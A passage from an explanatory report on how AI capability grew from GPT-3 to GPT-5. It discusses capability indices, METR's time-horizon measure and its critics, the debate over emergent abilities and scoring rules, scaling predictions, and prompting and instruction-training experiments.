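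Such a change of scale can straighten a gentle curve, but it would not remove a sudden bend. Epoch AI did not compare its two joined lines with smooth exponential growth. Its test shows that progress did not follow a single straight line on that scale, but it does not show that the pace changed suddenly.

The S-shaped curve is also a choice. Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line capped at 0% and 100%, which predicted held-out scores about as well. They also dropped random groups of benchmarks and found that the estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the overall rise than for its exact shape.

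If developers prepare their models for well-known tests, the scale might overstate how capable those models are. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies had used in their publicity with benchmarks that they had not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference could have been due to chance. This is some reassurance about recent models, but the check covered only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so it is of little use for judging the comparison with GPT-3.

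A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair, and some did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis in which a second number, nicknamed "Claudiness", accounted for much of the remaining variation. It was high for models that were strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

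The index is therefore best suited to detecting a break in the trend. It contains no information about how a model reaches its answers. It also cannot show whether the tasks that are hard for models have become more like those that are hard for people, because it has no task-by-task results from people.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR's time horizon expresses capability in human working time, which most readers understand more easily than capability units. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

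Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST contains software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and RE-Bench contains long research tasks in machine learning. The researchers wrote the third collection, SWAA, to add very short tasks. A program can score almost all of the tasks.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. An AI model normally gets six separate attempts at each task.

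The last step is to fit a curve to the results. In the form given by METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), it amounts to

probability of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, with one important change. They infer a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures difficulty in advance by timing people.

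The average β in METR's original data was about 0.6. With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes. Success therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, and a model with a two-hour horizon can still fail many shorter tasks.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

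METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of 228 tasks. The table compares the original estimates with the new ones. A dash means METR did not remeasure the model, and each confidence interval is for the latest estimate in its row.

| Model | Release | Original 170 tasks | Larger set of 228 tasks | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | — | 0 to 8 seconds |
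| GPT-3 stand-in | 2020 | 9 seconds | — | 4 to 15 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | — | 18 to 84 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so its current values for recent models differ somewhat. The table still shows how much the choice of tasks matters, since GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

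Since 2019, the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days, which is more than threefold growth a year. METR found that exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Since the start of 2024, the horizon has doubled faster, every 109 days on the original tasks and every 89 days on the larger set. These recent estimates are based on fewer models, and the change in tasks alone moved the estimate by 20 days.

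Another online post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent speed to rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning, and argues that this growth cannot continue once such training takes up a large part of the computing budget. The straight-line trend in Epoch's index shows no such slowdown up to June 2026, but it ends too early to rule one out.

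The two ends of METR's chart represent different kinds of work. GPT-3's nine-second horizon comes from its success on the shortest tasks, such as answering a question, since it failed every task of a minute or more. GPT-5's horizon depends mainly on projects in which a model has to issue many commands and correct its own mistakes. The trend from seconds to hours may therefore be continuous and still include new kinds of task.

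The longest tasks cause a different problem, because METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. It also needs tasks that the best models fail, because otherwise the curve has no clear upper end. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. An apparent leap among the newest models may therefore result from a shortage of hard tasks.

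METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

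### Objections to the time horizon

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace skilled workers. One reason is that the tasks are unrealistic. Most have a clear goal and an automatic score, few penalize mistakes, and none involves working with other people or AI systems. Another is that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people drawn from its own circles.

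METR accepts much of the objection that its tasks are unrealistic. It describes them as much cleaner than paid work and compares a model's time horizon to what a new employee or freelancer could do without knowing the project. It also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. The horizon is therefore a weaker guide to real work, but it can still be used to compare models, since GPT-3 and GPT-5 were both tested on artificial tasks.

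The objection about the testers affects the length of the horizons more than the trend. If the testers took twice as long as typical experts on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would not change. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. That is possible, because METR timed people on most of the shorter tasks but had to estimate the times for most of the longest ones.

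The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

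This finding makes the recent speed-up look more real. On METR's original tasks, the best horizon rose from about 5 to 30 minutes between March 2023 and October 2024, almost entirely within the easy range. It then rose to nearly 5 hours in 13 months, a larger proportional gain in less time, over a range where gains are harder. However, METR calculated these horizons with the assumption that Fithian rejects, so his method could give somewhat different values.

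METR's chart has also been criticized as a guide to tasks outside the test. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from it greatly exaggerate the length of task that AI can complete in research at OpenAI and Google. He says the gap is widening, because the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If he is right, the chart is a poor guide to the pace of change in real work, though it could still rank GPT-3 and its successors correctly on well-defined tasks.

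METR's own comparison of subjects also suggests that a time horizon needs to be stated with the type of task it covers. METR found exponential growth in several fields, but the horizons differed widely, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. Some tests were unsuitable because how long a task took humans hardly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR excluded a test from its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%.

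### Checking one scale against the other

Capability scores and time horizons come from largely different data, so each offers a check on the other. Ho and colleagues found a strong relationship between the two, which accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The table applies this conversion to the three capability estimates above. Epoch AI reports the 36-fold and 25-fold increases, using METR's original data. The last row combines GPT-3's old value with the new values for its successors, because METR did not test GPT-3 on the larger set.

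| Source of the estimate | GPT-3 stand-in | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores, converted | 26 seconds | 4.0 minutes | 2.6 hours | 9-fold | 39-fold |
| METR's original tasks | 9 seconds | 5.4 minutes | 2.3 hours | 36-fold | 25-fold |
| METR's larger set | 9 seconds (old value) | 3.5 minutes | 3.6 hours | 23-fold | 61-fold |

All three rows show very large growth in both periods. The larger increase was from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in the original METR data and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in the other two rows.

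Much of the disagreement comes from the estimate for GPT-4, because both the gain from GPT-3 and the gain to GPT-5 are measured against it. A lower estimate makes the first gain smaller and the second larger. METR's estimate for GPT-4 fell when it changed its tasks, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose, which made the second gain larger still. The margins of error are too large to be sure which gain was larger.

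The different GPT-3 stand-ins probably also contribute, because only the one used for the capability score was trained to follow instructions. The converted value of 26 seconds is not far from the 36 seconds that METR measured for a version of GPT-3.5. The conversion is least certain for GPT-3, because Ho and colleagues fitted it mostly to much stronger models.

Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 covers nearly all of that range. A rough count of only the doublings outside it gives 3.7 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 2.2 from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the original tasks or 2.8 on the larger set. By this count, the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger, even in the data where it first appeared smaller.

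The estimates agree more closely over the two periods combined. From GPT-3 to GPT-5, the horizon grew about 370-fold according to the converted scores, 900-fold on METR's original tasks and 1,400-fold on the larger set. That is between 8.5 and 10.5 doublings in just over five years.

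## Scaling studies: whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Capability indices and time horizons compare models that differ in size, training data and method. Scaling studies mainly vary size, so they can show whether growth alone makes new abilities appear suddenly. OpenAI ran one when it built GPT-3.

### The eight sizes of GPT-3

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of nearly the same design, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest is known as GPT-3. The table shows how all eight scored on three tests when the prompt included solved examples. In the symbols test, for example, a model has to turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into "succession".

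| Parameters | SuperGLUE average | Removing inserted symbols | Two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 50.2 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 350 million | 56.2 | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| 760 million | 56.8 | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 60.0 | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 64.3 | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 63.6 | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| 13 billion | 66.9 | 27.3% | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 73.2 | 67.2% | 100% |

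The SuperGLUE averages come from a practice set, so GPT-3's figure differs slightly from its 71.8 on the official test.

On most tests in the study, as on SuperGLUE, scores rose fairly smoothly with model size. Arithmetic was the clearest exception. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got 12% of two-digit additions right, and the 13-billion-parameter model got 56%. On three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored below 10%, while GPT-3 reached 80%.

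The last step may look steeper than it was because of the model sizes tested. GPT-3 has more than 13 times as many parameters as the next largest model, while each of the other models is at most about three times as large as the one before it. Three-digit addition could have improved gradually across that gap and still appeared as a leap in the results. Two-digit addition is stronger evidence of a sudden change, because the score rose by 44 points when model size only doubled.

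The prompt also affects the model size at which an ability seems to appear. The 13-billion-parameter model got 15% of the two-digit additions right with no solved examples in the prompt, 73% with one, and 56% with fifty. A tester who used no examples would have concluded that two-digit addition appears somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters, but would have placed it lower after using one example.

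GPT-3 had probably not memorised the three-digit additions it was tested on. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for 2,000 of these problems and found only 17. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. The smaller models may have lacked any such procedure, which would be a difference in mechanism. But the experiment recorded only answers, so it can't show what changed inside the models.

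The models' skill at predicting text improved much more evenly. Researchers measure it by the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. Earlier work had found that loss falls by about the same percentage each time the amount of calculation used in training (the compute) grows tenfold. Brown and colleagues found that this trend continued over a further hundredfold increase in compute, with only slight departures. So loss can fall steadily as models grow, while scores on a particular test stay near zero and then rise sharply.

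### What researchers called emergent abilities

Researchers at Google and other institutions collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and adds that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the smaller models' results. On a chart, the score stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

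| Ability | Models near chance level, or without the ability | Models that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 models below 13 billion parameters | GPT-3 model with 13 billion |
| The same arithmetic test | LaMDA (Google) below 68 billion | LaMDA with 68 billion |
| MMLU, average over 57 subjects | Models with about 10 billion or fewer | Models with 70 to 280 billion |
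| TruthfulQA, on giving truthful answers | GPT-3 at every size | Gopher with 280 billion |
| Word in Context, on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | GPT-3 with 175 billion, Chinchilla with 70 billion | PaLM (Google) with 540 billion |
| Better answers to word problems when the prompt shows worked steps | Smaller LaMDA models | LaMDA with 68 billion |

The two arithmetic rows show that the required size varies between models, since LaMDA needed about five times as many parameters as GPT-3 for the same test. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower these thresholds. Results from later small models support this. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solved more than half of a sample of school word problems. TruthfulQA is a special case, because its creators chose questions that GPT-3 got wrong.

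The most instructive example is Word in Context, on which GPT-3 scored no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was GPT-3's design, which reads text only from left to right, and suggested that a model of similar size that reads in both directions might do better. PaLM kept the left-to-right design, used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3, and scored above chance, so more scale could fix the failure without that change in design.

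Wei and colleagues did not claim to know why abilities emerge. They suggested that a model may need enough layers to work through a problem with many consecutive steps, and enough parameters to store the facts on which it is tested. They also said the scoring might be partly responsible.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

That possibility became the main objection to emergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of scoring rule. Grading the same answers with a different rule can turn a sudden improvement into a gradual one.

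Suppose a problem has ten steps, and an answer earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of a full answer = p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Full answers correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Between the first two rows, accuracy per step rises by 15 points and the share of full answers rises by 49 points. Between the last two, a 4-point gain in accuracy per step raises the share of full answers by another 30 points. Below 60% accuracy per step, the model would complete fewer than one problem in a hundred, so a chart of full answers would look almost flat while accuracy per step improved from 30% to 60%.

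A scoring rule can also hide progress when a task has only one step. On a multiple-choice question, only the model's most probable option counts. A model that gives the right option a probability of 20% and a wrong one 60% gets no credit. It still gets none if those probabilities move to 45% and 46%, but it gets full credit once they reach 46% and 45%. If many questions are about equally hard, models may start getting most of them right at about the same size.

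Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the idea on addition. According to Quanta Magazine, they gave credit for partly correct answers and found that larger models produced more accurate sequences of digits. Wei and colleagues had already seen something similar in six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Even where small models scored near chance, the probability they gave to the correct answers rose with size.

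The argument works best for long answers. Two-digit additions have answers of only two or three digits, so all-or-nothing scoring multiplies few per-digit accuracies together. If the two digits of an answer were right independently of each other, the scores in the GPT-3 experiment would imply an accuracy per digit of about 30% at 2.7 billion parameters, 34% at 6.7 billion and 74% at 13 billion. This calculation is rough, because one missed carry can spoil two digits. But the estimated accuracy per digit still rises steeply within one doubling of size, which multiplication across digits cannot explain. Counting only the most probable answer might explain some of that rise.

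Wei and colleagues had two further reasons to doubt that scoring alone explained the sudden gains. Several of their examples, including MMLU and Word in Context, are multiple choice, so partial credit is not an issue. Even where only the final answer counts, scoring doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rises above chance when it does. They also couldn't use the falling loss to predict the model size at which a score would rise sharply.

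### Whether users need the whole answer

A common reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that the strict scoring rule is the relevant one because people want correct answers, and a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that a scoring rule should be judged partly by what it shows about mastery of the task, not only by its mathematical form.

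The reply is right for any single task. A program with an 80% chance of getting each step right completes a ten-step job about one time in nine, and few people would rely on it. At 99% per step, it completes the job about nine times in ten. The share of complete answers in the business-school cases likewise grew much faster than the partial-credit score.

The reply is weaker for work as a whole, because tasks differ in length. Under the same assumptions, a model that is 80% accurate per step can complete tasks of about 3 steps half the time, rising to about 13 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 at 99%. Someone whose tasks all take ten steps would see the model become useful quite suddenly, while someone whose tasks vary in length would see it become able to do a growing share of them. METR's time horizon measures this kind of growth, and it rose from seconds to hours without any single date at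 which models became useful.

Partial answers also have some value when a person can check and fix them. A translation with one clumsy word still saves work. GPT-3 got about a quarter of four-digit sums right, which saves none, because the user has to redo every sum to find the correct ones. How sudden an improvement feels therefore depends on the user's tasks as well as on the model. The need for whole answers supports the claim that newer models can do new kinds of task, but not the claim that progress departed from its trend, since p¹⁰ rises sharply even when p rises steadily.

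### Jumps that remain on smooth measures

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is incomplete if some abilities still appear suddenly under a smooth scoring rule. The question remains open. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, presents emergent abilities as a real phenomenon and then notes that researchers dispute whether they appear suddenly.

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a very small model, with 3.6 million parameters, to write in the style of Shakespeare one character at a time. Early in training, its output changed abruptly from fragments to recognisable words. They liken this to a phase transition, such as the boiling of water, and argue that such changes are a general feature of training.

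The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The loss, the standard smooth measure, showed no such transition. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so a steady gain in accuracy per letter would make the number of correct words rise quickly, as in the ten-step example. Hong and Hong's result may be a case of the effect that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. It also concerns one small model during training, whereas the dispute is about what happens when developers train larger models.

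Hong and Hong also summarise a better-known result called grokking. Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The networks learned the practice problems almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, they suddenly began to solve the new problems too. Rubin and colleagues treat this mathematically as a switch from a solution that memorises the examples to one that captures the rule.

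Grokking is good evidence that small, gradual adjustments to a network can change its mechanism. It is doubtful that anything similar explains GPT-3's arithmetic. The networks that grokked were trained repeatedly on a small set of problems, while GPT-3's training went through most of its sources fewer than three times and covered less than half of the largest one.

Some jumps may instead come from variation between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers and changed only the random seed, which sets chance details of training such as the starting parameters. The results fell into two clusters, one good and one poor, with few in between. To rule out an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, the researchers then measured each model's loss on the answer token it predicted worst, which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities.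 The two clusters remained under this measure.

This matters for GPT-3, because Brown and colleagues trained only one model of each size. If, hypothetically, 20% of runs at 6.7 billion parameters and 60% at 13 billion ended up in the good cluster, a chart with one run per size could easily show failure at the smaller size and success at the larger, although only the odds of success had changed. The difference between a good run and a poor one would still be real and abrupt, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to a threshold in size.

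The most direct challenge to the scoring-rule argument comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which reports tests on MMLU and C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, using models saved at many points during training. Accuracy stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain level, then rose. The paper repeats the analysis with two smooth measures, one of which is the probability that the model gave to the correct option.

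The other smooth measure was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the true value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. On a four-option question, a model that gives every option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. If it moves to 40% for the right option and 20% for each of the others, its score improves to 0.48. So the Brier score can improve long before the model is sure of the answer. Yet both measures also stayed flat until the loss fell below the same level, and then improved.

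That is fairly strong evidence that the jump on MMLU doesn't come from scoring only the top answer. But even on a smooth measure, a jump can come from learning one skill that the format requires, rather than from suddenly acquiring knowledge. To choose between options labelled A to D, a model has to connect each letter with the text beside it. Until it can, the probability it gives the correct letter may stay near 25% however much it knows.

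These researchers propose defining emergence by loss instead of size. They call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This helps explain why the size thresholds in the table above vary so much. A small model trained on more or better text can reach the same loss as a larger one, and should then gain the same ability.

Few-shot prompting may also account for some of the jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites Lu and colleagues, who concluded that supposedly emergent abilities come from learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language combined. Brown and colleagues' results partly fit this, because solved examples generally helped their larger models more than their smaller ones. If Lu and colleagues are right, many separate jumps could come from models getting better at one skill, using examples in the prompt.

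### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

Wei and colleagues also define emergent abilities as unpredictable, and researchers have tested this by extending trends from smaller models. Finnveden (2020) made one of the earliest attempts in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, using the eight model sizes in the GPT-3 study. He grouped the tests into 11 categories and rescaled all the scores so that chance was 0 and the maximum was 1.

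He plotted these scores against each model's loss. A plot against size would have been misleading, because OpenAI had trained the smaller models on far more text than was efficient for them. He then extended most of the trends with straight lines and S-shaped curves. He used published formulas relating loss to model size and data to estimate how much compute a given score would require.

Scores in most categories rose at similar rates and in fairly straight lines. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, using questions people wrote to fool earlier models. Finnveden did not extend these three with straight lines, and he also left ANLI out of the S-shaped curves. He thought narrow tasks such as arithmetic improve suddenly because a model that has learned the method can apply it every time. He expected the straight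 lines to be too optimistic above about 90% and the S-shaped curves to be somewhat too pessimistic, but acknowledged that this was speculation. It is hard to tell where an S-shaped curve will bend when nearly all the data come from before the bend.

He later compared the trends with three newer models, using updated formulas for the effect of size and data on loss. Google's PaLM roughly continued the trends. Its successor, PaLM-2, was slightly above or slightly below expectations, depending on how he interpreted the only available figures for its size and training data, which came from a press leak.

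For GPT-4, he used an outside estimate of its training compute, about 65 times that of GPT-3. GPT-4 scored above the trend on grade-school science questions, below it on tests of common-sense pronoun use and reading with arithmetic, and close to it on completing descriptions of everyday events. Its average was on the trend. He had expected it to be slightly higher, because OpenAI had improved its methods as well as using more compute.

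This comparison is a weak test of whether GPT-4 was a leap. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the original analysis, and models were already scoring close to the maximum on those four. None of them was a pure test of arithmetic or unscrambling, where the earlier jumps had occurred. The result is evidence against a dramatic break on ordinary language tests between 2020 and 2023, but the comparison could easily have missed sudden gains elsewhere.

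Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) describes a more systematic check, called a back-test. The researchers collected results for models of 36 sizes and 11 designs, whose training compute varied about 100,000-fold. They hid the results of the strongest models, fitted an S-shaped curve to the rest and compared its predictions with the hidden scores.

Extrapolating the curve across a tenfold increase in compute gave an average error of 6 percentage points on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. The errors grew with larger increases, and GPT-4 was nearly two tenfold increases beyond GPT-3. If all the known models scored near chance, the curve also could not show when scores would begin to rise.

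Individual tasks were harder to predict than averages. Epoch AI's prediction error was below 10% for more than half of the tasks but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice ones. This may explain why Brown and colleagues found smooth gains while Wei and colleagues found many jumps. If a hundred abilities each appear suddenly at a different model size, their average can still rise smoothly. A smooth average is therefore evidence against one general leap, but it doesn't show much about whether any single ability appeared suddenly.

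Studying more models can also make an apparent jump look less abrupt. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, gathered results for 77 publicly available base models from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained in much the same way. A single number for general capability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three numbers accounted for about 97%.

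Their method has two steps. Within each family, capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute:

capability = θ × log(compute) + ν,

where θ and ν describe how efficiently that family turns compute into capability. An S-shaped curve then converts capability into a score on a particular task, and this curve is the same for every family. The family's training method determines how much capability the compute buys. Once the capability is known, the method has no further effect on the predicted score.

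Ruan and colleagues report that several of the abilities that Wei and colleagues called emergent follow a smooth curve on this scale. They predicted the rise from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, a Meta model from 2023, and predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a series of actions using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. With three to five models in a family, a steep curve is hard to tell from a sudden jump. Adding models from other families fills in the gaps between data points.

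This is the best evidence that emergence is often predictable, but the predictions require models whose scores on other, ordinary benchmarks already show how capable they are. Nobody could have used this method in 2020 to predict when models would solve hard programming problems, because most of the necessary models did not exist. A smooth curve can also be very steep, so an ability may still appear within a small range of compute.

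### More scale and better methods

Even if scores rise smoothly as a developer scales up a single training method, they may not have risen smoothly from 2020 to 2026. Developers changed their methods several times in that period, and a new method can raise capability without any increase in compute.

In Ruan and colleagues' fits, Llama-2 is 0.27 units of general capability above OPT, an earlier Meta family, at about 10²³ training operations. A tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.13 units on OPT's line, so OPT would have needed more than 100 times as much compute to close the gap. Extending OPT's line that far is unreliable, but it gives a rough idea of the effect of better data and training. A 2022 forecast that extended OPT's line would have been accurate for larger OPT models but far too low for Llama-2. The 2021 estimate of the size needed to reach 40% on MATH was wrong partly for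 the same reason.

Most of the evidence supports the first claim for average scores. Loss fell smoothly as GPT-3 models got larger, most test scores rose fairly smoothly, and Epoch AI's back-tests predicted average scores to within a few points. The evidence supports the claim less well for individual tasks. Scoring rules and gaps between model sizes explain many of the jumps. They probably don't explain why MMLU performance is flat at first even under smooth measures, and they may not explain GPT-3's rapid gain in two-digit addition.

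These studies give the second claim limited support, and only up to 2023. PaLM-2 and GPT-4 stayed near a trend fitted to older models even though their developers had changed the training, which suggests that the new methods had not yet caused a visible break on ordinary language tests. None of the studies covers reasoning models, the largest change of method since then. The capability indices are better evidence for the years after 2023, and they show progress speeding up in 2024.

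## Experiments on what produced the gains: prompting, training and familiarity with the tests

A better training method can raise a model's scores without making the model larger. It might teach the model something new, or only help it use what it had already learned from text more reliably. Researchers try to separate these effects by changing only the prompt, or by giving different models the same extra training. The results are evidence of how much of the later performance came from abilities that GPT-3 and similar models already had.

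"GPT-3" again refers to different models in these experiments. The table shows which one each early study started from.

| Change | Starting model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt show their working | text-davinci-002, 2022 | GSM8K score more than doubled |
| "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt | text-davinci-002, 2022 | 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K |
| Instruction training | Original GPT-3, 2020 | People preferred the new model's answers 85% of the time |
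| A trained checker picks from many attempts | Original GPT-3, after practice on GSM8K | About 33% to about 55% on GSM8K |

### Asking the model for its working

In ordinary few-shot prompting, each example gives a question and then its answer, so the model also answers at once. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight examples that also showed the working. In one, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The sample answer shows that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6. Given such examples, large models wrote out steps for new problems too.

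The method helped most on hard problems. On one-step problems it made little difference and sometimes lowered scores. Small models gained nothing, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical.

To find out why writing out the reasoning before the answer improved scores, Wei and colleagues tried several variations on two Google models. Writing a row of dots before the answer gave the model extra calculation but hardly changed its score. Writing the reasoning after the answer did not help either. The benefit therefore seems to come from the steps themselves, each of which the model can use to work out the next. The researchers also read 50 solutions with correct answers and found sound reasoning in 48, so lucky guesses explain few of the successes.

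Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, raised scores sharply without giving the model any examples, by adding "Let's think step by step" before each answer. The score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, and the score on GSM8K rose by 30 points. GPT-4 later scored 92.0% on GSM8K, so the added sentence closed 37% of the gap to GPT-4 in percentage points, or 39% in log odds. A tester who left the sentence out would have badly underestimated the model.

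The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-002 had already been trained to follow instructions. These two studies therefore show that a successor of GPT-3 had unused ability, but not that the 2020 model had as much.

Earlier models were sensitive to the prompt too. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-3 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Changing only the order of the examples in the prompt raised its accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

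The format of a question can also hide ability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, gave open models the same tasks in easier and harder formats. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model must find the price of the coat. The harder format required the model to write the answer, while the easier one tested only whether it gave the correct $1.50 a higher probability than the tempting $3. Models did better in the easier formats, and the difference was largest for those with fewer parameters or less training.

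A demanding format therefore exaggerates the gap between weak and strong models. This matters little for LAMBADA, where GPT-3 only had to continue a text, but more for METR's tasks, where davinci-002 failed partly because it could not keep to the required command format.

### Instruction training and answer-checking

In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained the original GPT-3 further. GPT-3 first learned to imitate good answers that people had written to sample requests. People then ranked several answers to each request, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

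People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what was wanted, so part of InstructGPT's advantage came from GPT-3 misinterpreting requests. People even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3.

Instruction training used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's original training. It also lowered scores on several standard tests unless OpenAI mixed in ordinary text prediction. Both facts suggest that it mainly made the model's existing abilities easier to use, rather than adding to its knowledge.

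Cobbe and colleagues found unused ability of another kind when they introduced GSM8K. They trained GPT-3 on its problems, then had it write 100 solutions to each new problem. A second model, trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones, picked the best. With this checker, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 175-billion-parameter model without it. Both models often produced a correct solution among their attempts, but not reliably on the first.

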